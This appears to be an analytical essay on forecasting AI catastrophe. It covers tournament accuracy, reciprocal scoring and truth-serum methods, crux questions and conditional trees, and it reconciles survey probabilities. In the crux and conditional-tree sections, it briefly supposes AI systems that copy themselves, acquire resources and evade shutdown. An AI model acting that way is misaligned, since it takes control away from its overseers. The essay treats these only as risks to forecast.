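Testing forecasters on ordinary events takes fewer resolved questions than testing them on rare ones, but it still takes many. In a simulation in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, 100 questions were enough to show a statistically significant difference less than half the time, even when one forecaster was considerably better than the other. With enough questions, an organizer could identify people who forecast accurately in the short run and trust their long-run forecasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait. However, its own data come from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, and skill that lasts from one season to the next may not extend to forecasts of events decades away.

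The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a partial test of forecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had each given to four AI results that came true.

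| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, the figures would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect language models improving faster than expected. If we count them as one question and use the averages, the experts' advantage is only about 2.5 to 1.

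The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

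Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

Accuracy on the 38 questions also had no statistically significant correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. So the tournament gives no reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse, but it doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would appear as 0.15, which would not be statistically significant in about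 half of studies this size.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

A distant resolution date also makes it hard to reward careful work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who is asked whether a company will go bankrupt and will be paid later by that company. The forecaster will be paid only if the company survives, so the best answer is a 0% chance of bankruptcy, whatever the real risk. Someone forecasting a global catastrophe has the same incentive.

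Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding people for predicting another group's forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the method as follows:

1. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Members of each group research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit their own estimates.
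3. The organizer takes the median estimate of each group.
4. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between that person's estimate and the other group's median.

The organizer can pay the prizes the same day, even if the question is about the year 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating. If forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is a natural one to converge on.

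Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can still agree on a careless one. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If they win a prize only when all three answers match, any of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, they have to do it too to win. The method therefore depends on recruiting people with a reputation for effort.

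Forecasters may also care about the truth for its own sake. If α is the weight a forecaster puts on being right and π the weight on the prize, the best estimate to submit is

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

A forecaster who believes the risk is 2% but expects the others to say 0.5% should submit 0.5% if only the prize matters, and 1.25% if the two weights are equal. Karger and colleagues avoid this conflict in their model by assuming that everyone's evidence is unbiased and that people have no better guide to the others' evidence than their own. Each forecaster's estimate of the truth then equals their prediction of the others' answers.

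The researchers tested the method with 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and told each group that its prizes would depend on either accuracy, closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, or a lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale.

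| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for predicting superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Participants who tried to predict the superforecasters' forecasts gave central estimates about as accurate as those of participants paid for accuracy. The first group's ranges were slightly worse, a statistically significant difference. Both groups did better than the lottery group.

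As Lehmann points out, this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters, whose own prizes depended on the real outcomes. They could reasonably expect the panel to be close to the truth, so they had more reason to answer honestly than if two equally skilled groups had been predicting each other. The experiment shows that people work harder when someone will compare their answers with those of good forecasters, but it can't show that good forecasters are right about events several decades away.

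### Peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring is one of several methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check. Another, peer prediction, uses one person's report to predict someone else's. Suppose inspectors examine AI models for a dangerous flaw that 20% of models have. An inspector sees warning signs in 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. A second inspector examining the same model has a 57% chance of seeing warning signs if the first saw them, and a 14% chance if the first did not.

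The organizer asks each inspector only whether there were warning signs. The organizer treats a yes as a 57% forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will also report warning signs, and a no as a 14% forecast, then scores the forecast against the colleague's report using the Brier score. An inspector who saw warning signs and expects the colleague to be honest has an expected penalty of 0.25 for reporting them and 0.43 for denying them. Inspectors therefore do best by answering honestly if everyone else does.

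However, if all the inspectors agree to report no warning signs whatever they see, each receives a penalty of only 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 if they are all honest. The method would reward them most for declaring every model safe. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which participants in a repeated game of this kind soon converged on false answers that paid more. Participants who received a fixed payment were more truthful. The game made cheating unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort, so a fixed payment might work less well for difficult forecasts.

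Peer prediction also requires the organizer to know the probabilities in the example beforehand. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes this requirement. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what share of the others will give each answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts call a model dangerous and the group predicted 15%, that answer earns ln(30/15), or 0.69 points. The answer "safe" loses 0.19 points, because 70% chose it and the group predicted 85%. People are rewarded separately for predicting the others' answers well. The method works because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so they should expect the group to underestimate how common it is.

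In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers didn't explain the scoring and only told participants that honest answers would earn the most. This often worked. In one study that Lehmann reviews, people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. With the assurance about honesty, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. But such results mainly show that people believed the assurance, which is true only if everyone else answers honestly too.

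Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and doesn't yet recommend any for practical use, because most are hard to understand and the evidence for them is weak. Reciprocal scoring is among the simplest to explain. It also uses numerical estimates, which suit forecasts of risk better than the truth serum's fixed set of answers. All these methods are meant to encourage honesty or effort, but forecasters who are honest and work hard can still be wrong.

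### When forecasters agree and are wrong

If all the forecasters share a mistake, they can predict each other perfectly and collect the full prize. Suppose everyone relies on a report that puts a risk at 1% when it is really 5%. They will all say 1%, and a forecaster who finds the error will lose money by correcting it, unless the other group is likely to find it too.

Karger and colleagues consider this problem for information that only one person has found. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding it independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. The group would therefore probably find the information, but it might not judge it well. Whoever finds it has to convince enough colleagues to move the group's median, and people with similar training may all dismiss it for the same reason.

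In Karger and colleagues' second study, conducted in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 and how much each of 13 policies would reduce them. The teams couldn't communicate with each other but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rankings of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to the forecasters' top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

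The teams were much less accurate about the number of deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The official 2020 count was within the range they considered plausible, and few people in August 2020 foresaw the coming winter. But the teams' agreement about policies was a poor guide to the accuracy of their death forecasts.

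Scoring people against a crowd can reverse their ranking, as the Mathematical Olympiad result shows. Himmelstein (2021) describes a "distance score", the squared difference between a person's forecast and the crowd's, as a possible way to identify good forecasters before the results are known. With the superforecasters' 2.3% as the crowd forecast, someone who said 2% would have had a nearly perfect distance score and someone who said 50% a very poor one. After AI reached gold-medal standard, their Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been 0.96 and 0.25.

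Lehmann cites more favorable evidence from an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on low-probability events. Scoring people against the group's combined forecast improved their accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcome. Such methods may therefore help when the group is roughly right and individuals are careless, but they can't correct a group that is wrong.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that predicting opinions is a weaker test than predicting events. They propose "shadowing" every forecasting question that won't resolve for years with a reciprocal question, which asks forecasters to predict their colleagues' forecasts. Forecasters get some feedback within days, and when the original questions resolve, researchers can check whether the people who best predicted their colleagues' forecasts also best predicted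 the events. This check would provide useful evidence about reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve in 2030, but it will never be possible for extinction.

A prediction of what other people will say is also easy to mistake for a prediction of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake in November 2025, in the first release from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It had asked members what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

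Two experts could both expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" for different reasons. One might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that about a quarter of the panel will read it as rapid progress, and so be almost certain that most of the panel will choose something else. The other might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticized the reporting because the question didn't ask for a probability. The institute corrected its wording and now describes 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

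### Crux questions

Researchers can look for crux questions, which resolve soon and whose answers would change a forecaster's view of a distant risk. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They had eight weeks to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

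The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but their estimates had barely converged. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policymakers' and the public's growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than the skeptics' arguments.

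To judge a possible crux, a forecaster estimates the chance that the answer will be yes and the long-run risk under each answer. The institute gives one example for each side of what a fairly good crux would look like.

| Forecaster | Risk now | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptical | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

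The current estimate has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities. For the concerned forecaster, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A forecaster whose numbers don't meet this condition already has a reason to change the current estimate. In both examples the more likely answer is no, which would slightly widen the gap between the two sides' estimates.

At least half of the participants in each group had a question whose answer would tell them roughly 5–10% as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The two groups usually had different questions. The concerned group's most informative ones were mostly about research on controlling AI, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities, which is relatively easy to check, was not a strong crux for either group.

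One of the best shared questions asked whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The expected effect is small partly because the skeptics thought a yes was so unlikely. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explains that they gave a yes about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A no would lower the estimate only to about 0.09%, because the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, has to equal the original 0.1%.

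A yes could bring the two sides slightly or much closer together, depending on how we measure the gap. If the skeptics moved from 0.1% to 1% and the concerned group stayed at 25%, the difference would shrink by less than one percentage point, but the ratio of the two estimates would fall from 250 to 25. The ratio is more useful to a government deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost, because a tenfold increase in the risk makes the precaution ten times as valuable.

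A more basic reason the cruxes were weak is that the groups disagreed mainly about timing. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median skeptic saw a 30% chance of AI causing extinction, halving the population or making people very unhappy, compared with 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this by 2450. We can't learn much from events before 2030 about which date is closer to right.

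The project covered only 22 people, and the institute recruited the concerned group through its funder and the Effective Altruism community, so other forecasters might find better questions. People's statements about how they would react are also forecasts. When the questions resolve, researchers can check whether forecasters changed their estimates as they said they would, much as they asked the laboratory-trial forecasters again after the result. They can at least ask a forecaster who promised to move from 0.1% to 1% but stayed at 0.1% to explain why.

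### Conditional trees

The crux project assessed its questions one at a time, so it couldn't show how people would react to a combination of answers. A conditional tree arranges crux questions in order of time, and forecasters estimate the probability of each answer given the earlier ones. It resembles an event tree, but its branches are observable signs of whether a risk is growing, which don't have to be steps in an accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's case study of such trees for AI risk dates from August 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forecasting Research Institute* page.

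In this invented tree, the forecaster predicts whether evaluators will find by 2028 that an AI system can evade shutdown, and whether governments will require independent safety tests by 2030.

| AI can evade shutdown by 2028 | Tests required by 2030 | Chance of this path | Risk of catastrophe on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (20%) | Yes (50%) | 10% | 8% |
| Yes (20%) | No (50%) | 10% | 20% |
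| No (80%) | Yes (25%) | 20% | 1% |
| No (80%) | No (75%) | 60% | 3% |

Multiplying each path's chance by its risk and adding the results gives an overall risk of 4.8%. If evaluators find the dangerous ability, the forecaster's estimate should rise to 14%. If governments then require tests, it should fall to 8%. Without the tree, a forecaster might react to both pieces of news in whatever way preserved their original view.

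Researchers can score the forecasts for the first two columns by 2030, then do the same with later questions. They can also ask several people to fill in the same tree, which shows whether they disagree about what will happen or about what it would mean. Ten yes-or-no questions create 1,024 paths, so a manageable tree has to be small and leave out most of what could matter.

The last column remains almost untestable. As with the slow and rapid AI scenarios, only one path can come true, and it will either include a catastrophe or not. If the forecaster said 3% and no catastrophe happens, that outcome would have been nearly as likely with a true risk of 0.1%.

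## Do published probabilities of AI disaster agree with each other and with base rates?

We can't yet score a forecast for 2050, but we can check whether it fits with other forecasts and with past rates. Two surveys from 2026 have enough published detail for this. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel in May and June, and MIT surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT study in full.

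At face value, the two sets of answers differ widely. The panel's answers imply about a 16% chance of a serious AI-driven event by 2031. If the risks in the MIT study were independent, its answers would imply at least an 85% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. But the two definitions of harm differ in almost every respect.

| | Panel: harm event | Panel: global catastrophe | MIT study: catastrophic harm |
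|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Within five years, deaths among those alive at the outset exceed 10% | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy and privacy |
| Cause | An "AI-driven event" | AI directly or, in a separate question, anything | Each of 24 AI risks on its own |
| Deadline | End of 2050 | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Late 2030 |
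| Assumptions | None | None, or slow or rapid AI progress | No additional measures against AI risks |
| Published figure | Median | Median | Mean |

### The panel's forecast for the next few years

If the harm event happens at all, experts and superforecasters both gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the forecasts for 2050 gives the probabilities for 2031 and 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute reports no timing forecasts from the general public, so the last row uses the experts' timing.

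| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |
| General public | 9% | 18% | 35% |

The first two columns are approximate because they multiply two medians, and the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give the event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance by 2050, and put 50%, 10% and 25% of that probability before 2031. Multiplying the medians, 62% and 25%, gives 16%, but the experts' own probabilities for the event happening before 2031 are 10%, 6% and 23%, with a median of 10%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the people who think the event most likely also expect it soonest, which is plausible but not certain.

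The experts' figures amount to a yearly chance of roughly 3–5%. This is close to the Jeffreys estimate for a harm that hasn't happened in ten years, which is 4.5% a year, or 29% over the next ten. The match only weakly supports the experts' figures, because other start dates and formulas gave estimates between 6% and 67% for the same decade. The match also depends on leaving out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, each of which killed more than 50 people. Counting them as AI-driven would raise the Jeffreys estimate to about 23% a year, so the experts either don't count them or don't consider them a guide to the future.

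Forecasts also depend on the damage threshold. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. Its 135 forecasters gave such an event a 75% probability, nearly five times the panel experts' 16%. The Metaculus question has twice the panel's death threshold and requires a malfunction, both of which should lower the probability, so its much lower damage threshold probably explains most of the difference.

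### What 18 risks above 10% add up to

MIT used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers before revising their own. The study ran from September to November 2025. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. If the 18 were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

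1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

The study's estimates for five of the risks are above 10%: 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design), 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralization, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. Using these estimates, 10% for each of the other 13 risks and 5% for each of the remaining six, the probability that at least one of the 24 occurs is 93% if they are independent.

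Neither percentage is a finding of the study. Saeri and colleagues say they did not assess the joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the figures. The calculation still helps test how much the risks would have to overlap for the two surveys to agree.

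The categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The list also includes competitive dynamics and governance failure, which are more causes of harm than kinds of harm. If a company rushed out an unsafe model and criminals used it to shut down several countries' power grids, an expert could count the disaster under five or six headings.

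The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the largest single figure, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, however much the risks overlap. The probabilities for the 24 risks add up to at least 2.5, and that sum is the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic, whatever the correlations. For the chance of any catastrophe to be only 21.5%, the overlap would have to be extreme, with each catastrophe involving about 12 of the 24 risks on average. The averages may not form one consistent forecast, since experts rated only the risks they knew about and each figure comes from a different group of between 34 and 163 people.

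So overlap alone doesn't explain the difference from the panel's 16%, especially since the panel's event requires only 50 deaths. The MIT study also counts harms that the panel leaves out. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, lists ten areas of harm and told experts to use the highest level that applied in any of them. "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, and so does a global loss of privacy. Including such harms probably matters most for the estimates on power centralization and false information.

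The MIT estimates may also include gradual losses, because MIT asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", whereas the panel asks about an event. One participant doubted that practical measures could keep the cost of discrimination by AI under $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The study doesn't specify whether experts should add up losses in this way, so some may have and others not.

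The format of the question may also have raised the answers. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no opinion who spread the points evenly would give "catastrophic" 20%. Even in a second scenario, in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures, the estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk. That includes exposure to toxic content, which one participant thought unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself within five years. The scale may partly explain why such different risks all received at least 5%.

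Using means instead of medians could change the estimates a lot. If seven experts give a risk 2% and three give it 40%, the mean is 13.4% but the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe, and the two measures diverge most in such cases. If the panel included a worried minority like the three experts in this example, its published medians would not show it.

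Which risks fall above or below 10% is also less certain than the headline suggests. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a slightly different group of experts could have put that risk on the other side of 10%. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing the risks, and accept that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

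The way experts were recruited may also be a cause. MIT found its experts through a database, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited through the first two channels, 20% completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and Sarma and colleagues list selection bias as a general weakness of expert surveys. However, the superforecasters gave the panel's harm event a higher probability than the AI experts did, so AI specialists are not always gloomier than forecasters.

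Different assumptions about the response to AI risks also explain some of the gap. The main MIT figures assume no additional action, while the panel's forecast for the harm event allows for whatever people do in response. With practical measures, the highest MIT figure drops to 12%, which is compatible with the panel's 16% if the risks overlap almost completely. If the risks were independent, their combined probability would still be at least 80%.

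Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which for a probability of 10% means a range of 1% to 100%. The two surveys can be reconciled only by explanations that nobody has tested. Possible tests include asking the panel MIT's question or asking MIT's experts for a single overall probability.

### Catastrophe from any cause

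A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post about the MIT study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they barely changed, AI might just have become associated with dangers that already existed. The panel's forecasts of global catastrophe help answer this because they cover both AI and all causes, and they can be compared with a historical rate.

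Steinhardt estimates a 0.2% chance per year of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Over the 74.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2100, that gives 1 − 0.998⁷⁴·⁵, or about 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the panel's forecasts without any assumption about AI progress, and the forecasts of four leading language models.

| Forecast | By 2050 | By 2100 |
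|---|---|---|
| Historical rate, any cause | 5% | 14% |
| Experts, any cause | 4.2% | 10% |
| Experts, any cause, if AI progress is rapid | Not reported | 15% |
| Experts, AI | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, AI, if progress is rapid | 5% | 10% |
| Language models, any cause | 8.5% | 19% |
| Language models, AI | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 15% for any cause is very close to the historical 14%, but the historical rate contains no catastrophes caused by AI. If the experts are right that AI alone contributes 10%, the comparison should be between the historical rate and what is left for everything else. Assuming the two kinds of risk are independent, the chance of a catastrophe from other causes is

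1 − (1 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.10) = 5.6%

That is about 0.08% a year, or two-fifths of the historical rate. The forecasts without an assumption about AI progress are almost the same, at 5.3%. A forecaster who kept the historical rate for other causes and added the experts' 10% for AI would get a total of about 22% by 2100.

The experts may have good reasons for expecting less risk from other causes. Recent decades have been unusually calm, and better medicine could prevent some deaths from epidemics. The experts may also be counting wars in which AI plays a part as AI risk, which would lower their figure for other causes.

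The historical rate is also too uncertain for the difference to prove a mistake. Steinhardt's record of events that killed at least 1% of humanity is consistent with true rates between 1.1% and 3.8% a year. On his curve, events ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent, which gives an 8–25% chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100. The experts' implied 5.6% is slightly below that range, and a steeper curve would lower the range.

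The definitions don't match exactly either. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so nearly 4% of the people alive today will die within five years without any catastrophe. Read literally, the panel's definition counts these deaths toward its 10% threshold, so a catastrophe would need to kill only about another 6%, which makes the threshold easier to reach than Steinhardt's. But Steinhardt's definition allows a disaster to last almost ten years rather than the panel's five.

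The language models' forecasts are higher than the experts', but they don't independently check the historical rate because the models were trained on much of the same material. The four models' probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but those questions resolve soon enough to score.

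Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, which we can observe, but the experts' answers imply that this would be of limited use. Suppose every harm event does $100 billion of damage, equivalent to about 45,000 deaths at the exchange rate in the institute's language-model forecasts. If events ten times as deadly are five times rarer, as in the curve Marani and colleagues fitted to epidemics, the experts' 62% for a harm event implies only about a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. The experts gave 2%. Unless frequency falls much more slowly with severity for AI than for disease, most of the risk they have in mind must come from something other than larger versions of the same accidents, and we would not learn much about it from a decade of data on smaller ones.

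### Which decisions depend on the number?

A disagreement between forecasts matters for a decision only if the break-even probability lies between them. For a safeguard that lowers the chance of a harmful event,

break-even probability = cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a government can pay $2.5 billion to monitor AI agents that operate power grids and payment systems until the end of 2031. The monitoring would prevent one in five of the panel's harm events, and each event would cost $100 billion. The break-even probability is 2.5 / (100 × 0.2), or 12.5%. The monitoring is therefore worth buying at the experts' 16%, where the expected saving is $3.2 billion, but not at the public's 9%, where it is $1.8 billion.

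The next table varies the price. For the MIT study, it uses 21.5%, the lowest total the study's figures allow, and 85%, the total if the risks are independent. Both include harms that monitoring power grids wouldn't prevent, so they only show how the decision changes with the probability.

| Cost | Break-even | Public, 9% | Experts, 16% | MIT, full overlap, 21.5% | MIT, independent risks, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
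| $0.2 billion | 1% | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $2.5 billion | 12.5% | Don't buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $10 billion | 50% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| $25 billion | 125% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The cheapest version is worth buying at every probability in the table, and the most expensive would cost more than it saved even if the event were certain. A government can therefore decide on those two without knowing which survey is right. The experts' 16% and the superforecasters' 18% lead to the same choice in every row.

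The other inputs can matter as much. If monitoring prevented one event in ten instead of one in five, the break-even probability for the $2.5 billion version would double to 25%, and the experts' forecast would no longer justify it. The same would happen if only half of the harm events cost $100 billion and the rest did little financial damage. An accident that kills 50 people also counts as a harm event, and the institute's summary doesn't give the share of the 62% that comes from accidents of that size.

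Even a low probability of a global catastrophe can justify heavy spending because the loss would be so large. At the same exchange rate of $2.2 million per death, 820 million deaths are equivalent to about $1,800 trillion, many times the world's annual output. A $100 billion program that removed 1% of the risk would break even at a probability of about 0.55%. The experts' forecasts for 2050, 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, are both above that. But if the program removed only 0.1% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 5.5%, which is above both forecasts. The decision then depends mainly on how well the program works, which forecasters have studied much less than the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject such a calculation for extinction because they consider the probability unreliable. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable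 to inform policy* notes, however, that Narayanan advises the panel and values its work.

Decisions about the speed of AI progress also have to account for its benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that gap grows steadily from zero today, rapid progress would prevent about 14 million deaths by 2050. It would also raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by four percentage points. If such a catastrophe killed 820 million people, the added risk would amount to about 33 million expected deaths. Expected deaths would equal deaths prevented if the added risk were 1.7 percentage points, so a modest change in the forecasts could change whether rapid progress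 saves lives overall.

This comparison leaves out most benefits, including a ten-year difference in forecast US life expectancy by 2100. It also treats a difference between two scenarios as the effect of choosing one over the other, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a known flaw of conditional forecasts. A world in which AI happens to progress slowly may differ in many ways from one in which governments deliberately slow it down, and the panel gave no probability for the second.
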